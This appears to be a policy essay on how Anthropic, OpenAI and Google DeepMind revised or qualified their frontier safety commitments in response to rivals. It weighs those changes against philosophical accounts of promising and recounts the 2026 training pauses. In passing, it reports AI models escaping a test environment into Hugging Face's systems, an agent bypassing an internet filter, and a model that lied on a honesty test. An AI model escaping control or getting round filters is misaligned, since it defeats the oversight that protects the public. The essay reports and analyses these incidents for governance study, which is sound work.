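Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. Instead, it said openly that it would no longer promise to meet the higher standard alone. Its main argument, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used the same replacement argument to justify its founding and now uses it to revise a promise. It adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

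### One threshold and its two lists

The policy covers four capability thresholds. The lowest applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The two lists are nearly the same at this threshold. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and it also expects to meet the industry standard.

They differ most at the threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if it observes or expects two normal years of progress in AI capabilities within one year, when automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to multiplying computing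 power by 9, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What every developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who misuse or steal the model | Complete ambitious security research; find more ways round its own safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | Even teams with the backing of leading states are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
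| Malicious employees | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Insiders with the fullest access, up to the chief executive, gain no significant help in causing one |
| The model's own goals | Assess its behaviour systematically, partly by examining its internal workings | It has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

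Anthropic could finish everything it has planned and still be unable to show any of the three results on the industry's list, because most of the company's own list consists of work to be done. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company met its goal of outdoing the bounty hunters, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters and compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. That is useful progress, but a hostile state's experts may be much better than the bounty hunters at getting round the filters.

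The company's list is also less binding than the old unilateral promises, and part of it is closer to a published work plan. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. It says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

The industry's list does not assume strict compliance. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement it is for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. The list also makes the security requirement depend on who complies. Developers must protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, but companies inside such a regime needn't guard against theft by one another. A rival that stays outside the regime may therefore increase the security that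 everyone else needs, yet elsewhere in the policy Anthropic gives the prospect of careless rivals as its reason for not promising that security.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three conditional commitments. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know about its rivals | What it then has to do |
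|---|---|---|
| It is in the lead, and has or will imminently have a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all those with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
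| General upleveling (copying a better safeguard) | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment for a company in the lead ends more easily than it starts. It applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence about every competitor, and it lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. In a fast-moving industry, a company that wanted to avoid delay could sincerely come to doubt its lead within weeks, so it would not have to lie to end the commitment.

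The commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that every competitor is careful, so a single careless one suspends it. If Anthropic had three close competitors and was 80% confident in the safety of each, independently of the others, it would be only about 51% confident in the safety of all three, which is far from strong evidence. Appendix A thus requires delay when Anthropic is well ahead or when everyone near the frontier is careful, but not when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The old promise covered that case, which matters most in a race.

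Anthropic would probably struggle to get the evidence anyway. In 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to its own research, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that by METR's calculation Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the doubling that the threshold requires, and that most of the relevant researchers leaned towards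 thinking it had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought in November that it had. Since people with this much access disagree about Anthropic, Anthropic is unlikely to get clear evidence about a competitor that shares much less.

Secrecy makes this worse. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that fuller disclosure might give others a roadmap. That worry is reasonable in a race, but a rival with its own version of Appendix A would need some of the redacted information to find out whether it had to delay. If every developer withholds such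 information for the same reason, they could all have sincere conditional commitments that never take effect. The companies' own caution therefore contributes to the assurance problem. An outside evaluator can help by publishing a conclusion without the technical details, as METR did, if rivals trust the evaluator.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner explains that the company based this on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner adds that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold. It is unclear whether the expected models are close enough to count as "imminent" under Appendix A. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

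Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarifies that the company may pause in situations other than the three, and says that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) says that it had this freedom under version 3.0 too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company has also used this freedom, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay that November. Still, any company can pause without a policy. People want commitments for the times when managers would prefer to carry on, and a freedom to pause makes no difference then.

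### Does the company need an ideal to aim at?

Rawls held that people acting in unjust conditions need an ideal to aim at. Anthropic uses its industry recommendations as such an ideal, calling them the "north star" for planning its safeguards and public policy work.

The political philosopher A. John Simmons defended Rawls's view in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He kept Rawls's conditions that steps towards the ideal be permissible, feasible and likely to succeed. He stressed that success means bringing the ideal within reach, not just improving things for now. An immediate improvement can be a mistake if it prevents something much better later.

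Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argues that people who want to reduce injustice should compare the options they actually have, and that they don't need the ideal at all to do so. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he points out that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest, and that knowing about Everest wouldn't help us compare them. Asking which option most resembles the ideal doesn't help either, as Estlund's two pills also show.

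Simmons answered that comparing two lower peaks settles which to choose only if both are on equally feasible paths to the highest one. This seems right where an early choice is hard to reverse. If Anthropic would permanently lose its influence through a strict unilateral pause, it has to consider more than next year's risk. But the reply also depends on somebody knowing the route, and a company that accepts danger now for the sake of a distant agreement may be wrong about whether its path leads there.

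Of Simmons's conditions, Anthropic worked hardest to satisfy feasibility. It chose plans that it considers difficult but achievable, and dropped promises that it thought one company might be unable to keep. Yet Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy certain models unless it had adequate safeguards, and a company can always keep a promise like that by not training the model, even if RAND is right that nobody can yet provide SL5 security. Anthropic doubted whether it could meet that safeguards condition and stay at the frontier.

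It is harder to say whether the new policy is likely to succeed, in Simmons's sense of bringing the industry closer to the recommended standard. Amodei describes one way that setting an example might work. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because he considers even the standard at Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate and because a company can set an example from second place. Also, if rivals do copy Anthropic, they may copy the 2026 policy, which no longer includes a promise to stop regardless of what others do.

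Permissibility is the condition the policy does least to meet. Anthropic has to explain in its regular risk reports why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but a favourable balance doesn't show that it may impose those risks on people who haven't agreed to them. The industry list states what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. If Anthropic releases a highly capable model without meeting that standard, it lacks an argument that it thinks any developer ought to have. The duty not to impose such risks is a duty not to harm, so Murphy's limit doesn't apply to it.

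Sen's approach fits a different part of the policy, one that doesn't require a picture of an ideal industry. Anthropic may at some point justify going ahead by marginal risk, the risk its systems add to the risk from other systems on the market. If it does so when risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

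However, a comparison can mislead if it leaves out relevant options. The policy's main argument compares carrying on with pausing alone while reckless rivals rush ahead, but it doesn't consider slowing down or publicly offering to stop if named competitors stop too. A series of comparisons can also hide growing risk. If every company releases models that are slightly safer than its rival's last one, each release looks like an improvement on the alternative while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

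Sen could accept an absolute limit on risk, because we can judge that some chance of catastrophe is too high without knowing what a perfectly safe industry looks like. The 2023 promise set such a limit on Anthropic's own conduct, and the rewrite turned it into a goal for the industry. I think this change matters more than the choice between Rawls and Sen, because a company violates a limit as soon as it exceeds it but can pursue a goal for years without reaching it.

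### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post on the day it came out. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also accepted that many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

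Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that he welcomed the risk reports and the published roadmap. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Critics who think the standard yields to pressure can also point to earlier versions. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, the same month it first had to apply that standard. Its reason was that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. In July 2026 it made the threshold for automated research harder to reach by adding a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without much help from AI. It explained that a constant rate of progress would give no reason to expect runaway acceleration. Both reasons are defensible, but a company revising its own rules can usually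 find a defensible reason. Yet four months after narrowing the threshold, Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had reached it. One would not expect that from a company that had changed the threshold to avoid reaching it.

Whether the rewrite broke a promise depends partly on what Anthropic had led people to expect. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who deliberately gives others an assurance they want must act on it unless the recipients consent otherwise or there is some special justification. The policy said Anthropic could amend it, which weakens the assurance but doesn't cancel it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published an essay in 2023 called *RSPs are pauses done right*, and readers who took such descriptions at face value were not being careless.

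Rivals also cannot release Anthropic from this promise by behaving badly, because Anthropic made it to the public, and the public has not breached anything. If the developers had instead made a pact with each other, one company's breach might free the others, much as Anne's phone call frees Bruno from his duty not to bother her.

Thomas Hobbes considered a related excuse in *Leviathan* (1651). Someone who has agreed to perform first may refuse if he comes to fear that the other side won't perform, but only if something new has given him reason for the fear. He can't be excused by a risk he already knew about when he promised. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might not follow it, and it wrote exceptions for such cases. It can more plausibly say that the speed of progress and the political climate were new. Even so, the 2024 exception applied when another developer had passed a threshold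 without safeguards or was about to. Anthropic said in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it changed the promise because of a forecast.

A better excuse appeals to the purpose of the promise. Suppose a babysitter promises to keep a child indoors and the house catches fire. She should take the child outside, because the parents wanted the promise for the child's safety and would release her from it if she could reach them. If keeping to the 2023 policy would leave the public in more danger, the public would presumably not want Anthropic to keep to it either. Unlike the babysitter, however, Anthropic stands to earn a great deal by breaking its promise and continuing to train models. It also has time to ask legislators or independent reviewers who have no stake in the answer, even if it cannot ask the whole public.

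Anthropic gave notice of the change before it reached the hardest thresholds, so employees, customers and governments could adjust. This makes the change much easier to defend than a quiet breach under pressure would have been. But to show that the public is safer without the promise, the company would have to identify the rival whose conduct made restraint dangerous, the safeguard that rival lacked, and the harm that Anthropic's own delay would have caused.

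## Rules that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has none

In 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to meet its strictest standards alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead have rules that let them lower the safeguards they require of themselves when a rival's are weak. These rules provide for partial compliance in advance, so a company that uses one isn't breaking its word, but it still has to justify the rule to the people who bear the risk.

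### What the rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An adjustment clause allows OpenAI to lower these requirements in one area because of what a rival has done there.

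Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider other developers' safeguards when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, though it has no separate clause for this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act, also allows comparisons between models. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks gives this provision its own heading, "Similarly safe or safer models".

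| Rule | Trigger | Procedure | Limit | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorously confirm this, then adjust safeguards in that area | No meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | Acknowledge the change publicly and share evidence that safeguards are still stronger |
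| Google DeepMind on misuse | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Weigh this with other factors before release | Remaining risk must be acceptable | None in the rule itself |
| Google DeepMind on theft | Security is below the recommended level but matches that of similar models | Judge whether it is adequate anyway | Security must be adequate | None in the rule itself |
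| EU Code | The model is at least as safe as a reference model with acceptable risks | Compare the two, then do less testing | The model's own risks must be acceptable | Report to the EU's AI Office |

Under the EU Code, a developer may not relax its safeguards just because a rival is careless. It may do without outside evaluators, for instance, if its model closely resembles one whose risks are already acceptable. But it must know that other model in detail, and it usually will only if the model is one of its own earlier ones or one that anyone can download. Signatories must also base their decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its risks are acceptable, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

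OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the EU Code and Californian law. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the rules for accepting risk make no exception for cases where rivals are careless. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Where those laws apply, the adjustment clause would therefore seem to let OpenAI relax only the safeguards that exceed legal requirements.

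A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends whether to release a model, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it assesses safeguards. The conditions of the adjustment clause do not apply to this assessment. OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it has not promised to disclose when it found safeguards adequate only because a rival was less careful.

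Meta's July 2025 framework built a comparison with other models into the threshold itself by reserving its most serious risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival released a model with the same dangerous capability, Meta's model might no longer be unique and could drop out of that level, even without an adjustment clause.

### Whether anyone has used them

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. The clause seems to still be in force. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI was still applying the old thresholds in September. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published that November, describes new reviews at each stage of development but does not announce a new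 version of the framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. Google DeepMind could have relied on a rival's weak safeguards without anyone outside the company noticing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the current version, finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Companies that have departed from their frameworks have given other reasons. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two such disputes. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to such models.

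GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was OpenAI's first model rated High in cyber capability. Critics said that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the requirement's wording was ambiguous and that it was meant only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI did not need to point to a rival, which suggests that removing the clauses that let developers relax safeguards in response to rivals would not by itself make the frameworks strict.

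### Hobbes on conscience and action

The moral case for such clauses is much older than AI. Hobbes held in *Leviathan* that the laws of nature, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements, always bind in conscience, meaning that people must want them to take effect. But he thought they bind in action only where people can follow them safely. Someone who kept every promise when nobody else did would let others prey on him and bring about his own ruin. Since the purpose of these laws is to preserve people, they can't require him to do that.

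OpenAI's clause fits this view quite well. The company still treats its original safeguards as the ones developers ought to have, and it promises to say so openly if it falls below them. This is better than concluding from a temporary excuse that the standard should be lower for everyone.

Hobbes attached two duties to the exemption, however. First, people who cannot safely follow the laws must still seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it. For a developer, that would mean working towards a rule that also binds its rivals. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards, but the adjustment clause does not require any such effort. Second, people must follow the laws once they have enough security that others will too. OpenAI's clause has no provision for restoring its safeguards when the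 rival improves its own.

The exemption does not extend easily to companies. Hobbes had in mind people who would otherwise be robbed or killed, whereas a careful developer usually stands to lose customers. That loss can be serious. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models during training adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A rival without such a system can use that computing power for something else. But a company can survive a disadvantage of that size, and even if it went bankrupt, the police and the courts would still protect its owners and employees.

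Hobbes thought that people are bound to act on the laws of nature only when they have security, which a government provides through its power to punish. A developer could fairly reply that no government yet forces its competitors to adopt the safeguard in question, but this shows only that the developer will lose business by complying. Hobbes's argument would be stronger for a country, or perhaps a company, that feared a rival would use very powerful AI to dominate it. Relaxing a filter that stops criminals from misusing one's model does little to prevent such domination.

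Hobbes's exemption also lets people protect themselves from rule-breakers. But when a developer relaxes a safeguard, any extra danger falls largely on the public, who have broken no rule and agreed to nothing. This would not have troubled Hobbes, who thought that without a government everyone has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. Few companies would want to defend a release on that basis. If the safeguard is part of a duty not to harm, the developer still owes that duty to the public when a rival fails in its own.

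### When withholding a capability protects no one

The marginal-risk argument is meant to answer this objection by showing that relaxing the safeguard adds no danger beyond that from systems already on the market. Suppose a rival's model will explain a dangerous laboratory technique to anyone who asks. A second developer's filter, which blocks the same question, stops an attacker only until he tries the rival's model. The filter also blocks scientists with legitimate questions. Removing it would then help the scientists without making the public less safe.

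This is the best argument for an adjustment clause, and it can hold in particular cases. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to test such claims for models that anyone can download. An analyst first identifies a threat, the risk that already exists without these models, and the defences against it, and then assesses the marginal risk, meaning the risk the models add. They found that the research available at the time was too limited to establish marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, which weakens claims that such models are harmless as well as claims that they are dangerous.

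Availability is also a matter of degree. If 100 people want to misuse a model and 80 of them would use the rival's unfiltered one instead, the developer's filter still stops the other 20. They may not know about the rival's model or have access to it, or it may be too weak for their purpose. The rival might also repair its filter next month, and if the developer had removed its own, the capability would still be available.

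The two models have to be comparable. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's model is High or Critical, but doesn't expressly require it to be as capable as OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies the Astra model as Critical because, with suitable tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A rival's High model that automates more ordinary attacks would not give anyone Astra's abilities. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk should prevent it from treating the two as equivalent, but that depends on OpenAI's own assessment.

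The argument does not work for every kind of danger. An attacker who wants instructions needs only one model that will give them, so a second source may add little. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds a danger of its own, whatever other models do. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. When the company assesses the risk of people misusing a released model, it can count other companies' weak safeguards in favour of release. For a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research, the listed considerations for release include the model's own tendencies but not other companies' safeguards.

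In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not been monitoring it because, as the company's chief scientist explained, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The model would have been no less likely to escape if every rival had also failed to monitor its models, so OpenAI could not have used its rivals' lack of monitoring to justify switching off its own.

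Security against theft falls in between. Google DeepMind (2025) calls it a collective-action problem, because one company's security is worth much less to society if others do not adopt similar measures. A thief who can use any sufficiently capable model will look for the least protected one. But Google DeepMind also allows itself to treat security below the recommended level as adequate if it matches that of similar models. If every company did this, they could all remain below the recommended level while each truthfully reported that its security was no worse than the rest.

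The same thing can happen with filters. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 10% if at least one of two companies' models has no filter, and 1% if both have one. When neither has a filter, each company can correctly say that adding one alone wouldn't lower the risk, but if both added one, the risk would fall by nine percentage points. A rule based only on each company's marginal risk gives neither company a reason to add a filter first.

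OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps prevent a race to the bottom, since two companies cannot each have stronger safeguards than the other. But the requirement is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards. If OpenAI's filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a newcomer's blocked 40%, OpenAI could weaken its filter to block 50% and still meet the requirement. If another newcomer blocked only 20%, OpenAI could go down to 25%. The requirement alone would keep OpenAI from dropping below its rivals, but it would let OpenAI lower its safeguards each time a rival with weaker ones appeared. Only its promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk could prevent that.

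### Eight releases and a moving baseline

That promise depends on what OpenAI compares the risk with. A rule might let a company release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk already on the market. Each released model would then count toward the baseline for the next company's model. The table gives the risk as a multiple of the starting level.

| Number of releases | Risk if each release becomes part of the baseline | Highest risk allowed if the baseline is fixed |
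|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.10 |

If each release raises the risk by 10%, the risk after n releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original. Eight releases would more than double it without any company breaking the rule. At one release every three months, this would take two years. Each company could publish an honest assessment showing that its own model made little difference.

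With a fixed baseline, the limit stays at 1.1 times the original risk however many models appear. This works only if the limit covers all releases together. If eight companies could each add 10% of the original risk, the total could reach 1.8 times the original risk.

No company has published a rule with these percentages. OpenAI promises to avoid a "meaningful" increase and Google DeepMind refers to "acceptable" risk, but neither gives a number. OpenAI does use fixed baselines elsewhere in its framework. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, and the thresholds for self-improvement use a 2024 baseline. Rivals' later releases therefore do not affect whether a model counts as High, but they can change the safeguards OpenAI requires for it, because the adjustment clause uses the risk that exists after the rival has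 acted as its baseline.

A fixed limit on total risk can be unfair to careful companies. If a reckless developer raises the risk by 12% on its own, it uses up the whole allowance, and nobody else may add any. Its competitors then have a complaint against the reckless developer, but not against the people the limit protects. A regulator could still allow a release that lowered the total risk, such as a model that helped hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their networks more than it helped attackers.

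### What a defensible clause would need

A defensible clause thus needs a fixed baseline. It also needs public notice, which OpenAI's clause already includes. Anthropic requires a public comparison with competitors in some circumstances when it relies on marginal risk. Google DeepMind could give such notice by stating, with each model release, whether it would have judged the risk acceptable if other developers had had good safeguards. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether a company has met its own standard or a rival's lower one.

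Someone other than the developer should also confirm what its rival has done. OpenAI promises to check this rigorously, but it would save money if it found that the rival lacked safeguards. It acknowledged in its November proposal that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outside analysts disagreed with OpenAI about which safeguards its own framework required, and Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the dispute before release. A dispute about another company's safeguards would be even harder to settle.

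Outsiders can confirm some of this. Researchers can buy access to a released model and test whether its filters block dangerous requests. These tests don't show how well the company protects the model against theft or whether it monitors its own systems. An adjustment clause is therefore easier to defend for filters than for security.

Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and speak to the engineers. If every frontier developer admitted such assessors, they could tell each developer's competitors whether a safeguard was missing without revealing how the model works. But assessors will not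 be much help with a company that refuses to admit them, and careless companies have the most reason to refuse.

Gallagher doubts that auditing is enough if companies keep writing the standards themselves. She points to American financial reporting, where an expert body writes the accounting rules under the oversight of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how companies should achieve them. Such a body, rather than the developer itself, could also decide when a rival's conduct justified an exception.

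An exception should end when the reason for it does. This follows from Hobbes's view that people must act on the laws of nature once they have security that others will too, and it would stop a rival's brief lapse from permanently lowering another company's safeguards. The strongest case for a lasting exception is a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't withdraw the copies. If that model reliably explains a technique to anyone who asks, another company could reasonably stop refusing to explain it. The company would still have to refuse questions that the downloadable model can't answer, and keep its own models secure.

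## Pausing alone or together: the calls and delays of 2023 to 2026

A developer that fears the race can also slow down, either by itself or only if its rivals do too. For years the leading companies did neither, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without waiting for anyone else, though their chief executives said the danger called for restraint by all developers.

The idea of a joint pause first attracted wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a verifiable pause that included every key developer, imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had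 signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping anyone from creating AI far more capable than people would be risky and difficult. It would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he rejected a pause at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Unlike OpenAI's objection, Amodei's would hold even under strict compliance, so if he is right, the pause the letter proposed would have achieved little even if every laboratory had followed it.

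### The calls and delays of 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted the option of slowing down. Their public calls for a slowdown mostly depended on what rivals or governments did, but the delays did not.

| Step in 2026 | Did it depend on rivals? | What continued | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: employees' statement | It asks for a way to slow down together | All work | None stated |
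| August: OpenAI pauses some training | No | Other development, more slowly | Two weeks of that training and a later start for its largest run |
| September: Amodei's first essay | Outside evaluators, no; limits on pace, yes | Training and releases | Access for evaluators, but no lost time |
| September: OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | No | Work on less capable models | A real competitive cost, according to OpenAI |
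| November: Anthropic delays its next model | No | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models | At least six weeks |

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers. They warn that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control them, and say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this work, but they don't promise to slow down themselves.

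Some of the signatories could have slowed a company down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The complaint is only partly fair, because a company can halt its own training but can't inspect its competitors. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But a company can become willing, and OpenAI stopped some of its own training within weeks.

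In his September essay, Amodei explained why he now wanted developers to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. But evaluators only make a company's conduct visible, and the steps that would slow Anthropic down all depended on other companies or governments.

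Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

OpenAI paused twice, each time after a failure of its own. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. According to *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses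 internet curbs* (2026) that the company would then pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI mentioned the cost of that pause and called for shared standards and limits on how capable AI becomes. OpenAI does not seem to have matched the delay Anthropic announced the same day.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

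UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from improving capabilities to work on alignment, security and monitoring during the pause, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Separately, Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and it would not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it.

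Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic's closest American rival is three months behind, the delay cuts Anthropic's lead over it by nearly half. The delay cuts a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers by between 12% and 23%. On these figures, competition from American companies, which are subject to the same laws as Anthropic, is a greater threat to it than competition from China.

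Critics doubt both the size of the sacrifice and the motive. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check that the delay happened because they never saw the original schedule. In October, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. It released two new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. The shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei published his essay, but an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, so the rise doesn't show that the essay pleased investors. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with investors believing that the delay would cost the company dearly.

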